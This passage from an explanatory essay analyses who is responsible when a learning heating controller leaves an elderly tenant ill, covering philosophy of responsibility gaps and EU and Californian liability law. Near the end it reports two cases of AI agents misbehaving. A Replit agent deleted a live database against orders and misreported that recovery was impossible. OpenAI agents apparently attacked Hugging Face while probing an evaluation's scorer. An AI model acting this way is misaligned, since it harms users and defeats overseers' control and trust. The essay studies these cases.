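However, a plan for approving updates controls changes only to the device. Suppose doctors come to rely on a diagnostic program and order fewer tests of their own, so that later versions learn from thinner records. The impact assessment could cover this if the manufacturer thought of it, but the guidance's summary of a plan refers to the impact of the modifications, and the doctors might change their habits without any modification. Similarly, the drifting flat's controller follows the same rule at step 100 as at step 1, so such a plan would never have applied.

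## Who is responsible: the responsibility gap and its critics

Suppose oversight of the flat fails. Owen is 79 and spends most of the day in the living room. Ruth gives up on the slow dial in November, and the controller treats her silence as approval. By February it is keeping the room at 17°C, the lowest temperature the landlord allows. Owen gets pneumonia, and his doctors conclude that the cold contributed to it. When his daughter asks who is responsible, she could be asking any of four questions.

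| Her question | What makes someone the answer | Who that might be |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what caused it? | Contributing to the outcome | The controller, the provider, the landlord, Ruth, the weather |
| Who is to blame? | Acting wrongly, with no justification or excuse | Depends on what each person knew and could have done |
| Who has to answer for it? | A role or relationship that entitles her to an explanation | The landlord, and the provider behind him |
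| Who has to pay? | A rule that assigns the cost | Whoever the law, a contract or an insurance policy names |

An insurer may have to pay without having caused anything, and the landlord may owe the daughter an explanation even if he did nothing wrong. The controller helped cause the illness, but it can't understand blame or give reasons for what it did.

### Matthias's argument

The philosophical debate about whether anyone is responsible for what learning machines do began with *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). The argument has five steps:

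1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had enough control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who runs it as described is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
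3. A machine that learns in use follows rules that change after it leaves the factory. Its maker can't fully check those rules or predict each action, and a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make some mistakes.
4. Often the operator can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that she lacks.
5. For a growing number of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

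Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. For the later steps, he imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot pet, AIBO. It learns that galloping saves battery power and injures a child while running around the flat. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on. Similarly, the heating controller learned that a cold living room saves energy and brings no complaints.

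Matthias also claims that society can't simply give up such machines, because simpler ones couldn't handle tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but his argument is much more convincing about blame than about payment. In another of his examples, a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a long radio delay. He says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance. Owen could also get compensation even if nobody deserved blame.

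The third step holds for some systems more than others. In the drifting flat, the controller followed a fixed formula, so anyone who knew how quickly the occupants adapted could have calculated how far the temperature would fall. In Owen's case, the provider couldn't have predicted that this room would be at 17°C in February. But it had written a reward that scores a cold room without complaints above a warm one, so it could have predicted that some rooms would end up cold.

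### The decision to release it and keep it running

One reply is that whoever decided to use the system did have control. Vallor and Vierkant explain in *Find the Gap* (2024) that people who deploy a learning system may be unable to foresee a specific accident, but they know the system is unpredictable and they could have chosen not to use it.

Suppose a provider sells 10,000 controllers, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance per winter of leaving a frail person dangerously cold. The provider can't tell which flats will be affected, but it should expect about five each winter. If the flats are independent of one another, the chance of none is below 1%. The provider needs these statistics when deciding whether to sell the controllers, because that decision covers all 10,000. Matthias dismisses such statistics because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error in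 one of them, but he is right only about the single lift.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that a car company's manager can deserve blame for putting a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody could sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure that the developers deserve blame, since they have less say in such decisions.

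Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without a proper warning, but adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. That is a poor excuse for a heating company, which could sell an ordinary thermostat, or a learning controller that never lets an occupied room fall below 19°C. Vallor and Vierkant report the objection that refusing to use unpredictable systems would mean losing their benefits even as they become safer on average. The heating example helps answer this objection, because a provider can often keep most of the benefits by limiting what the system may learn to do.

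The people running the system also make this decision repeatedly. The landlord may have had no reason to worry in November. But if his dashboard showed 17°C in January and Owen had written to him about the cold, he knew about the problem by then and had the power to act, however unpredictable the controller's learning had been.

On this reply, people are responsible for taking a risk, but not for everything that follows. Suppose the provider had tested the controller carefully, set a sensible minimum and monitored the results, and Owen fell ill through an interaction nobody could have foreseen. Nobody would then be to blame, as Matthias says. The reply leaves fewer such cases, but it can't rule them out.

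Other critics reject Matthias's first step, and *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) describes several of them. Santoro and colleagues point out that people are sometimes responsible for outcomes they couldn't control, as under strict liability, where the law makes someone pay without proof of fault. This shows that a duty to pay doesn't depend on control, but it doesn't show that the person who pays deserves blame. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that responsibility for dangerous products comes with being an engineer. Their argument is more relevant to blame, but an engineer who skips a safety check had control over whether to make it, so blaming her for skipping it is compatible with Matthias's first step.

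Johnson objects that the idea of a gap misunderstands both responsibility and how people develop technology. She criticises the assumption that the nature of a machine determines who can be responsible for it. She also regards the debate as largely about future machines. That view was questionable even when she wrote, since Matthias's examples included learning lifts already in use, and it is harder to maintain now that Cursor can retrain its coding agent every five hours. But somebody at Cursor chose that schedule and could lengthen it, so people can answer for the decision to retrain so often.

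### Is there a gap at all?

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that a responsibility gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's argument as two cases. If we can trace a machine's actions to people, we can hold those people responsible, so there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, then the demand for someone to blame was a mistake, and again there is no gap.

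The second half of this argument is a substantial concession to Matthias. Both sides accept that some harms may leave nobody to blame, but they disagree about whether that is a problem. Owen's daughter may not care whether "gap" is the right word for these cases. She wants to know whether her resentment has a proper target, and in these cases both sides would have to tell her that it doesn't.

Tigard offers the daughter more if she wants something other than blame. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he argues that people already adjust how they hold others responsible when those others can't understand a demand or respond to it in the usual way. Vallor and Vierkant give the example of dogs that bite. A dog can't justify itself, but its owner can answer for it, and people can insist that the dog behave better in future. The daughter could similarly demand that the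 provider explain what the controller did and change it. Tigard accepts that the controller can't answer for itself as a moral agent, so a person still has to answer for it.

Vallor and Vierkant agree that gaps in knowledge and control aren't unique to machines. Experiments in psychology suggest that people often don't know why they acted as they did, and that they invent reasons when asked. Yet people still hold one another responsible. Vallor and Vierkant think this practice is justified if it makes people more responsible over time. It works partly because both sides are vulnerable. When someone reproaches a friend, the friend can feel ashamed, fear losing the friendship and behave differently afterwards.

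They argue that this is often missing with automated systems, and they call its absence a *vulnerability gap*. The software can't feel reproach, and organisations often keep the people behind it away from those it harms. The engineer who decided to count silence as approval will probably never meet Owen or hear from his daughter. On this account, naming a responsible person isn't enough, because the harm must also affect that person in a way that matters to her.

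### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described a real gap, but only one of four:

- In a *culpability gap*, everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their part in what happened. The landlord can tell Owen's daughter that the controller chose 17°C, but not why.
- In a *public accountability gap*, a public body can't explain its decisions to citizens. This would apply if the landlord were a city council using software whose workings a private company kept secret.
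- In an *active responsibility gap*, people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The provider's engineers may think only about comfort and energy, while the landlord assumes that they have considered health.

Closing one gap can leave the others open. Compensation would pay for Owen's care but wouldn't explain the cold room to his daughter, and a rich company might prefer to pay occasional compensation rather than change its product. An explanation months later would come too late to keep Owen warm. The active responsibility gap is the only one people can close before anyone is hurt.

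They propose *meaningful human control*, which has two conditions. *Tracking* requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the reasons that matter. In the flat, those include Owen's health as well as Ruth's overrides. *Tracing* requires at least one person who understands what the system can and can't do, knows that she may have to answer for it, and can fulfil that role.

They concede that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable. In a footnote, they also accept that their conditions may exclude learning systems that can reprogram themselves in ways that don't demonstrably follow the relevant people's reasons. A controller that keeps learning from overrides could easily be one of these. Under their theory, such a controller should be changed or not used, but the theory alone would not identify who is to blame for harm it has already done.

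### When a gap might be welcome

Accepting some responsibility gaps requires deciding which ones. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Simpson and Müller compare learning systems to bridges. Society accepts that a bridge sometimes collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept similar accidents with AI if developers keep the risk as low as is technically feasible, both overall and for each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for learning systems. Leaving that decision to engineers could let them set the standard by which others judge them.

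Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are good. He has in mind *tragic choices*, in which a person has two moral obligations and can't satisfy both. For example, a housing association with too little fuel in a cold week might have to choose between heating Owen's flat and heating one with a newborn baby. Whoever decides may feel guilty either way, and others may blame her for a choice that had no right answer. A machine could weigh the same considerations without suffering. But Danaher argues that people are spared this guilt and blame only if they accept that nobody is responsible for the machine's choice.

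The argument has limits, most of which Danaher states himself. It covers only tragic choices, and only machines that people have good reason to trust. Delegating too much could weaken people's own moral judgement. Companies could also pretend that a choice was tragic to escape blame, so he wants people to discuss openly whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it. If the machine then does serious and unexpected harm, an insurance fund could compensate the victims without making any individual liable.

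Humans still make the decision to delegate, and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argues that they keep all their responsibility for the outcome. Danaher disagrees, because the decision to delegate can be fully justified even when every possible outcome is regrettable. For example, two parties who take a dispute to a good arbitrator have made a sensible choice, whatever the arbitrator decides.

Owen's illness would probably not qualify, because the choice between the landlord's saving and an old man's health has a fairly clear right answer. Also, nobody discussed beforehand whether the saving justified making Owen less comfortable. The designer chose a weight for energy and a rule for silence, and the controller then let the room cool.

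### Many hands

Each reply so far depends on finding someone who made a decision, but there are often too many such people. Dennis Thompson described this *problem of many hands* among public officials in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. When many people contribute a little to a harm, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci stress that bureaucracies had this problem long before machine learning. Learning systems worsen it by adding contributors and making each contribution harder to see.

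A hypothetical example shows how strange the results can be. Suppose Owen falls ill only if the room drops below 18.5°C. The room starts at 21°C, and three people each do something that lowers it by one degree: a designer counts silence as approval, a manager increases the weight on energy, and an installer puts the temperature sensor too close to a radiator. The room falls to 18°C, and Owen falls ill. Any one of the three could have prevented the illness by acting differently, because the room would then have fallen only to 19°C.

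Now the landlord switches on an energy-saving mode that lowers the temperature by another degree. The room is at 17°C, and it would have been at 18°C if any one of the four decisions had not been made. Each of the four can truthfully say that Owen would have fallen ill anyway. The first three gained this excuse only because a fourth person was careless too, so it can't be a good one. Blame must depend on more than whether one person's action alone made the difference. It can also depend on whether each person took a risk that she should have recognised as part of a larger one.

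That still leaves one serious illness and four people who are each slightly at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that rules based on individual fault handle such cases poorly. The problem of many hands is better dealt with before the harm, by giving one person the job of checking the combined effect of everyone's actions. If the landlord had agreed to check the lowest temperature in each flat every week, his failure to do so would be easy to identify, whatever the other three had done.

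### Blaming the nearest person

When many people share responsibility for a harm, the blame may fall on whoever was closest to it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a *moral crumple zone*, because the person absorbs blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. As Danaher summarises her argument, users of automated driving systems can be unfairly blamed for accidents while the systems' owners and controllers escape blame, even though users typically have no say in how the systems are designed or how they operate.

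In the flat, that person is Ruth. She turned the dial up repeatedly and stopped because it seemed to do nothing. Because she was in the room with the dial, anyone looking back after Owen went to hospital can still ask why she didn't turn it up. She appeared to have control but had little, much as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment could formally refuse dangerous commands but mostly approved them.

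Vallor and Vierkant's idea of a vulnerability gap may explain why blame would settle on Ruth. She lives with Owen, knows his daughter and will feel the reproach, whereas nobody in the flat could name the engineer who wrote the formula. That makes her the easiest person to hold responsible, although she has the least power to prevent another case.

However, the person nearest to a harm sometimes deserves part of the blame. A landlord who ignored three letters couldn't avoid blame by calling himself a crumple zone. Blame depends on what someone could realistically have known and done with the time, information and controls they had.

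### The user who trained the system

Unlike the operator of an ordinary machine, the operator of a system that learns from inferred reward can be blamed for helping to train it. Ruth used the controller, but she also helped to train it, because it learned different things from her early overrides and her later silence.

The accusation is correct about causation. The controller's reward favoured a warm room only while Ruth kept turning the dial, so Owen might have stayed well if she had continued.

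Matthias nearly addresses this question when he writes that the makers of learning machines transfer part of their control to the environment, including a potentially large number of users. But users don't necessarily gain the control that the makers lose. Ruth influenced the controller without knowing it, and by the first step of Matthias's argument, influence without knowledge isn't enough for responsibility.

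Danaher mentions proposals to treat responsibility for machines like responsibility for trained animals. An owner who trains a dog chose to keep it and intends what it learns. A dinner guest who slips the dog some meat may also teach it to jump at the table, but if the dog later knocks over a child, few people would blame the guest as much as the owner. Ruth is more like the guest, because the landlord chose the controller and the provider decided that her reactions would train it.

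*She knows that she is training it.* Suppose the controller's app tells her, "Your adjustments teach the system what you like." She keeps using it, so she arguably consented, and she has less of an excuse for what it learns. But the message doesn't tell her that the system also learns when she does nothing, or that it will apply what it learns to Owen. In Matthias's account, a manual passes responsibility to the operator because it lets her predict what the machine will do, and this message doesn't let her do that.

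Her consent is weak too, because the landlord picked the system and her alternative was to find another flat. Giving the message much moral weight is also a problem, because if telling tenants about a duty of care were enough to transfer it to them, a provider could reduce its own responsibility by writing a longer message.

Now suppose she knows that silence counts as approval, sees Owen shivering every evening, and could turn up the heat with a working dial. She then bears some blame. She would bear most of it even with an ordinary thermostat, since a considerate flatmate who sees someone shivering turns up the heat. The training makes each omission somewhat worse, because leaving the dial alone tonight also makes the flat colder tomorrow.

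*She games it.* Ruth discovers that the controller has a daily energy budget. If she turns the temperature down from her office each afternoon, it learns to save the heat for the evening, when she is at home, so Owen spends his afternoons at 17°C. She knows what she is teaching the system, wants it to learn that, benefits from the result and could stop at any time. She doesn't intend to harm Owen, but she knows he is at home, so she deserves substantial blame.

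Even if Ruth is seriously at fault, that doesn't excuse the provider, which built a system that one occupant can train to turn off another's heating. Damages have to be divided, so a larger share for one person means a smaller share for another. Blame doesn't have to be divided this way, so Ruth's fault need not reduce the provider's.

*Somebody else bears the harm.* If Ruth agreed to try an experimental controller, understood the risk and then fell ill herself, her agreement would weaken her complaint but not Owen's. He trained the controller too, since it counted his untouched dial as approval, but he didn't know that and never agreed to it. It would be perverse to blame him for his illness on the grounds that he helped train the system. The neighbour downstairs, whose heating bill rose as the flat above her cooled, has an even clearer complaint, because she had no dial through which to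 train the controller and no agreement among the people upstairs could have covered her.

Each user has less power when a provider pools what it learns from many users. If it trains one model equally on reactions from 10,000 flats, Ruth's reactions make up one ten-thousandth of the training, and she couldn't noticeably change the result even by behaving perfectly. Each person who gave a thumbs-up to a flattering chatbot answer was in a similar position. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite a comparison with pollution, where it makes little sense to hold individuals legally liable for their tiny shares, although others may still criticise them or use policy to change what they do. Someone who organises thousands of users to give false reactions has far more power, and so has less excuse.

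The comparison with pollution is, if anything, too harsh on an ordinary user. A driver can know that her car produces exhaust, but Ruth can't tell from using a thermostat what a company will infer from her leaving it alone, and she can't correct that inference in other people's homes. The provider, however, could stop counting silence as approval in all 10,000 flats with a single update.

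## Who answers in law and in practice

The provider's power to change all 10,000 controllers with one update also matters in law, because under new European rules on defective products, a manufacturer that can still update a product generally remains liable for defects that develop after the sale. These rules are more useful to Owen than the AI Act, which regulates how companies build and run AI systems but doesn't set out compensation for the people those systems injure.

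### A product that keeps learning

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer has to pay for damage that a defective product causes. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not fault. Software is a product, so a company that develops an AI system commercially counts as a manufacturer. A cloud service counts as part of a product if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer controls the service. One of the Directive's examples is a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge, so a service that decides when to heat a flat should qualify too.

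Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. Under the preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay without settling Matthias's question of who is to blame.

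Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. This defence isn't available if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, and being able to send updates counts as control. A provider that can update the controller in the flat therefore can't argue that the device was fine when it left the factory and only later learned to keep the living room cold. If the controller worked offline and the provider had no way to update it, the provider could make that argument, but Owen could reply that the defect was the rule that counts silence as approval, which was there from the first day.

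A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. The standard is the most advanced knowledge anyone could have consulted, regardless of what the company knew. The provider would probably struggle to make this argument, because Krueger and colleagues described in 2020 how a system can appear to improve by driving away the users it serves worst.

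Learning can turn a controller into a new product in law. If product safety rules don't set their own test, a change counts as a *substantial modification* when it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. The law then treats the product as newly supplied on the date of the change, which restarts the time limit for compensation. That limit is normally ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A provider might try to prevent a restart by predicting in its risk assessment that the controller could learn to leave people cold, but it would then have documented the danger before selling the product.

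### Getting hold of the evidence

Owen can't inspect the reward formula or the data from other flats. Once he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The provider may have to create new documents, such as a readable summary of its logs. If it doesn't comply, the court must presume the controller was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if the controller did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because Owen would have to explain how a machine-learning system works internally, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

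Disclosure doesn't help if nobody kept the evidence. Courts should presume a defect if a product can't record its operation as the law requires. But the AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a controller for a single flat probably isn't high-risk. A provider that deleted its override history every week might therefore have little to disclose, without breaking any logging rule.

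It is also hard to show from statistics alone that the cold caused a particular person's illness. Suppose that 2% of frail people in warm rooms get pneumonia in a winter, compared with 3% of those in rooms at 17°C. Of 1,000 frail people whose controllers keep them at 17°C, 30 fall ill, and about 20 would have fallen ill anyway. With no other evidence, the chance that the cold made the difference in any one case is a third. If each person has to prove that this is more likely than not, all 30 lose, and the provider pays nothing for the ten extra illnesses. The provider pays for all 30 if courts presume the causal link in every case. The European Parliament and Council did not define "likely" as a percentage, and standards of proof differ between countries. Owen has better evidence than the statistics, because his doctors examined him and concluded that the cold contributed.

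### Where the new rules apply

The Directive covers products first supplied or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave 9 December, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. Older products stay under a 1985 directive. A controller from 2025 whose later learning amounted to a substantial modification might come under the new rules, because the law would treat it as newly supplied, but a court would have to decide that.

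People generally can't rely on a directive against a private company, so each member state also has to write the Directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished and Lithuania as having only started. Reed Smith's survey is more specific, giving the number of Lithuania's act and the date its parliament adopted it (25 June).

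Germany published its new product liability law on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In late summer, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

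The national laws are supposed to give the same level of protection, but some differences could affect a case like Owen's. German courts can order disclosure from people who aren't being sued, so Owen could sue the provider and still ask for the landlord's dashboard records. If the landlord withheld them, the court could penalise him but wouldn't presume that the controller was defective. Finland doesn't let manufacturers argue that the defect was undiscoverable. Finland and Sweden also plan to help claimants who have difficulty proving their case, even if the difficulty isn't "excessive", which may conflict with the Directive.

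The United Kingdom still uses rules based on the 1985 directive. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales provisionally proposed extending them to software and AI, and requiring courts to consider what a product learns after supply. Legal 500's *First Sight Of Landmark Proposals To Reshape Product Liability* (2026) expects final recommendations in late 2027.

### Blaming the machine

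In California, a company that loses the argument about defects can't then argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The rule, now the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars this defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone.

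The section doesn't make anybody liable, so the injured person still needs an ordinary legal claim, such as negligence. Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available (California Legislature, 2025). Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

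In practice, the ban may be easy to avoid. The provider can't tell a Californian court that the controller decided by itself to keep Owen cold, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the controller would learn. This is much the same as Matthias's argument, restated in terms of foreseeability, and the same reply applies. A company that sells thousands of these controllers can expect some rooms to be kept cold, even if it can't predict which.

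The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is an early decision on a similar excuse. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. Another page on the website ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and booked two flights, and Air Canada refused the refund.

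Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that customers didn't have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

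The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly, giving no information about how the chatbot worked and failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. The case was also about a false statement, not a change to somebody's home. Still, it suggests how a court might treat a landlord who blames the controller, since he too chose to let software deal with people he owed a duty of care. Owen would still have to prove carelessness, as Moffatt had to.

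### Owen's claims

Suppose the landlord bought the controller in 2027, in a country that has adopted the Directive.

Owen has a fairly strong claim against the provider. He has to prove that the controller was defective and that the defect contributed to his pneumonia. He can point out that it treated silence as approval, kept learning from that silence, and had no safeguard for a room where somebody spent the whole day in the cold. The provider's best reply is that the landlord allowed temperatures down to 17°C and that plenty of healthy people live at that temperature. Courts judge safety by what the public at large may expect rather than by what Owen personally needed. However, the public in rented flats foreseeably includes old people, and a warning in the manual wouldn't make a defective controller safe.

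If the controller was defective, carelessness by the landlord or Ruth doesn't reduce what the provider owes Owen, though the provider may be able to recover part of the money from them under national law. Only Owen's own fault could reduce his compensation. The provider might argue that he was at fault for never touching the dial, but he had no reason to know that leaving it alone was training the controller.

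*Against the landlord*, Owen would usually rely on tenancy law or negligence. The Directive leaves such claims in place. If a lease or housing code requires a certain standard of heating, Owen might not need to discuss the AI at all. For negligence, he would generally have to prove that the landlord owed him a duty of care and contributed to his illness by failing to meet it. In California, for example, people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property.

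This claim depends heavily on what the landlord knew. If his dashboard showed 17°C in January and he ignored Owen's letter, he will find it hard to argue that he was careful. If he never received a letter and the dashboard showed only costs and overrides, he could say that he bought a reputable product and received no complaints. Owen would then have to prove that a careful landlord would have checked the temperature.

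The Product Liability Directive's presumptions don't help with negligence. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to address this, but withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, a causal link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, and given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The Act would not help Owen much, because his controller is probably outside its high-risk rules.

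The landlord could also take on the provider's legal role. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. It also becomes the provider if it makes an ordinary AI system high-risk by changing its purpose. An employer might do this by using heating data to monitor its workers' performance. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it generally still has to cooperate and share technical information.

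Article 25 transfers only regulatory duties. Compensation falls under a separate rule in the Product Liability Directive, and that rule isn't limited to high-risk systems. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. Choosing 17°C from a menu that the provider designed would hardly count as a substantial modification. Ruth's overrides wouldn't either, because the provider built the controller to learn from them.

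Owen's claim against Ruth is weak. Legal systems are often reluctant to make one adult pay for failing to protect another, and Ruth didn't know what the controller was learning from her silence. The claim would be stronger if she had deliberately trained it to save heat for her evenings, because she would then have actively made Owen's afternoons colder. Even then, she probably has less money than the provider, which Owen can sue without proving that anyone was careless.

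Other people in the building fare worse. If mould ruins Karim's suitcases, he can claim for them as damaged property. Under the Directive, the neighbour downstairs can't claim her higher heating bill and Ruth can't recover the cost of moving out, because it excludes purely financial losses. Owen can't claim for being cold all winter if he never became ill.

### Who could have changed what

Legal roles don't always match practical control. Matheson advises makers of medical products to establish, for each digital element that affects safety, who can change it, who reviews its performance and who decides when to fix it. The same exercise for the flat gives this:

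| What needs controlling | Who controls it | What they could have done for Owen |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | The tenants produce it, but the provider decides which reactions count | The provider could have asked each tenant directly, or used a sensor that detects cold hands |
| The reward rule | The provider | Stopped counting silence as approval |
| The permitted actions | The provider sets the outer limits, and the landlord chooses a range within them | Either could have set a minimum of 19°C |
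| The updates | The provider | Tested each new version on a household that never complains |
| The review | The landlord sees one flat and the provider sees all of them; the tenants see only the dial | The landlord could have checked the temperature weekly, and the provider could have looked for flats that were both cold and quiet |

Ruth appears only in the first row, where she has no say in how the controller interprets her. The provider appears in every row, which supports making it the first to pay. The landlord's share is smaller, but he had the quickest remedy, because he could have raised the minimum temperature the day he read Owen's letter.

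If the landlord could rewrite the reward rule, for example by raising the weight on energy, he would share control of the second row and the division would change. A contract between the two companies could settle who ultimately pays, but it couldn't remove Owen's claim against the provider, because the Directive doesn't allow contracts to limit liability towards the injured person.

### From a cold room back to a reaction

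To show how the controller came to choose 17°C, an investigator would need to follow the change backwards. That takes a record of:

1. the command, the time, and the data the controller had when it gave the command;
2. the version of the model that chose it;
3. the reactions on which the provider trained that version, and the reward it assigned to each;
4. the version of the reward rule that assigned those rewards;
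5. the temperature and humidity in each room before and after.

The third item is difficult because the controller learned most from the evenings when nobody touched the dial, and a log of overrides contains nothing for those evenings. The provider would have to log every quarter-hour scored as approval. Over 92 four-hour evenings from November to January, that makes 1,472 entries worth 0.1 points each (again using the illustrative scores), and no single entry explains the result. The log would also show in detail when people were at home, so the provider would need to limit who could read it and how long it was kept.

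Frequent retraining makes tracing harder. If the provider retrained its model every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, it would produce about 440 versions in those 92 days. Each version would learn from reactions to earlier ones. The provider could remove Ruth's silent evenings from the data and retrain one version, but it couldn't tell from the remaining data how the tenants would have reacted to a different version.

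An investigator can still find out when the behaviour changed if the provider has kept every version. She can test versions in the same simulated flat, with an occupant who is cold but never complains. If the model switched only once, from keeping the flat warm to leaving it cold, she can test the middle version, rule out half of the remaining versions, and repeat, which takes at most nine tests for 440 versions. If the behaviour went back and forth, she may have to test them all. She can then look for a change in the data or the reward rule just before the switch.

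Tracing is much easier if a system stores what it learns as text, as Gao and colleagues' writing assistant does. A controller could save "living room: occupants accept 18°C, inferred from 12 evenings without an override". If someone had shown Owen that record, he could have said it was wrong.

The claimant doesn't need the full chain of events to win in court. If the controller leaves a silent person cold whenever it runs in a simulated flat, that is good evidence of a defect, whichever evening it learned to do so. The full chain is more useful for dividing the cost between companies and preventing the next case.

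### Two incidents

Outside the courts, people have so far obtained answers mostly through publicity. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent also wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it. Lemkin described this in public posts, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, offered a refund and said that the company was separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

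Lemkin got an answer within days, and the separation addressed the cause, since an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it. But he had a large audience, which a tenant with a cold living room usually lacks. The new Directive wouldn't have helped Lemkin even if it had applied. It covers data loss only when the data aren't used for professional purposes, and it generally doesn't compensate people who can restore their data at no cost.

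In the other incident, the company behind the agents took longer to recognise them as its own. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found only on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during an evaluation. OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings on 26 August.

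Stanciuc reports that the European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The Product Liability Directive would be little use to Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under it. The Directive also exempts a manufacturer that proves it never put the product on the market or into service, so it might not cover a model still in testing. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes harm during testing as part of the renewed debate over liability. The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law to cover testing and development.

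Neither incident is known to have involved a reward inferred from people's reactions. Replit's agent was working from written instructions. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. In both incidents, the victims could also identify the damage within days. In the flat, the temperature fell over months, and Owen might never have suspected the controller if his daughter hadn't asked.
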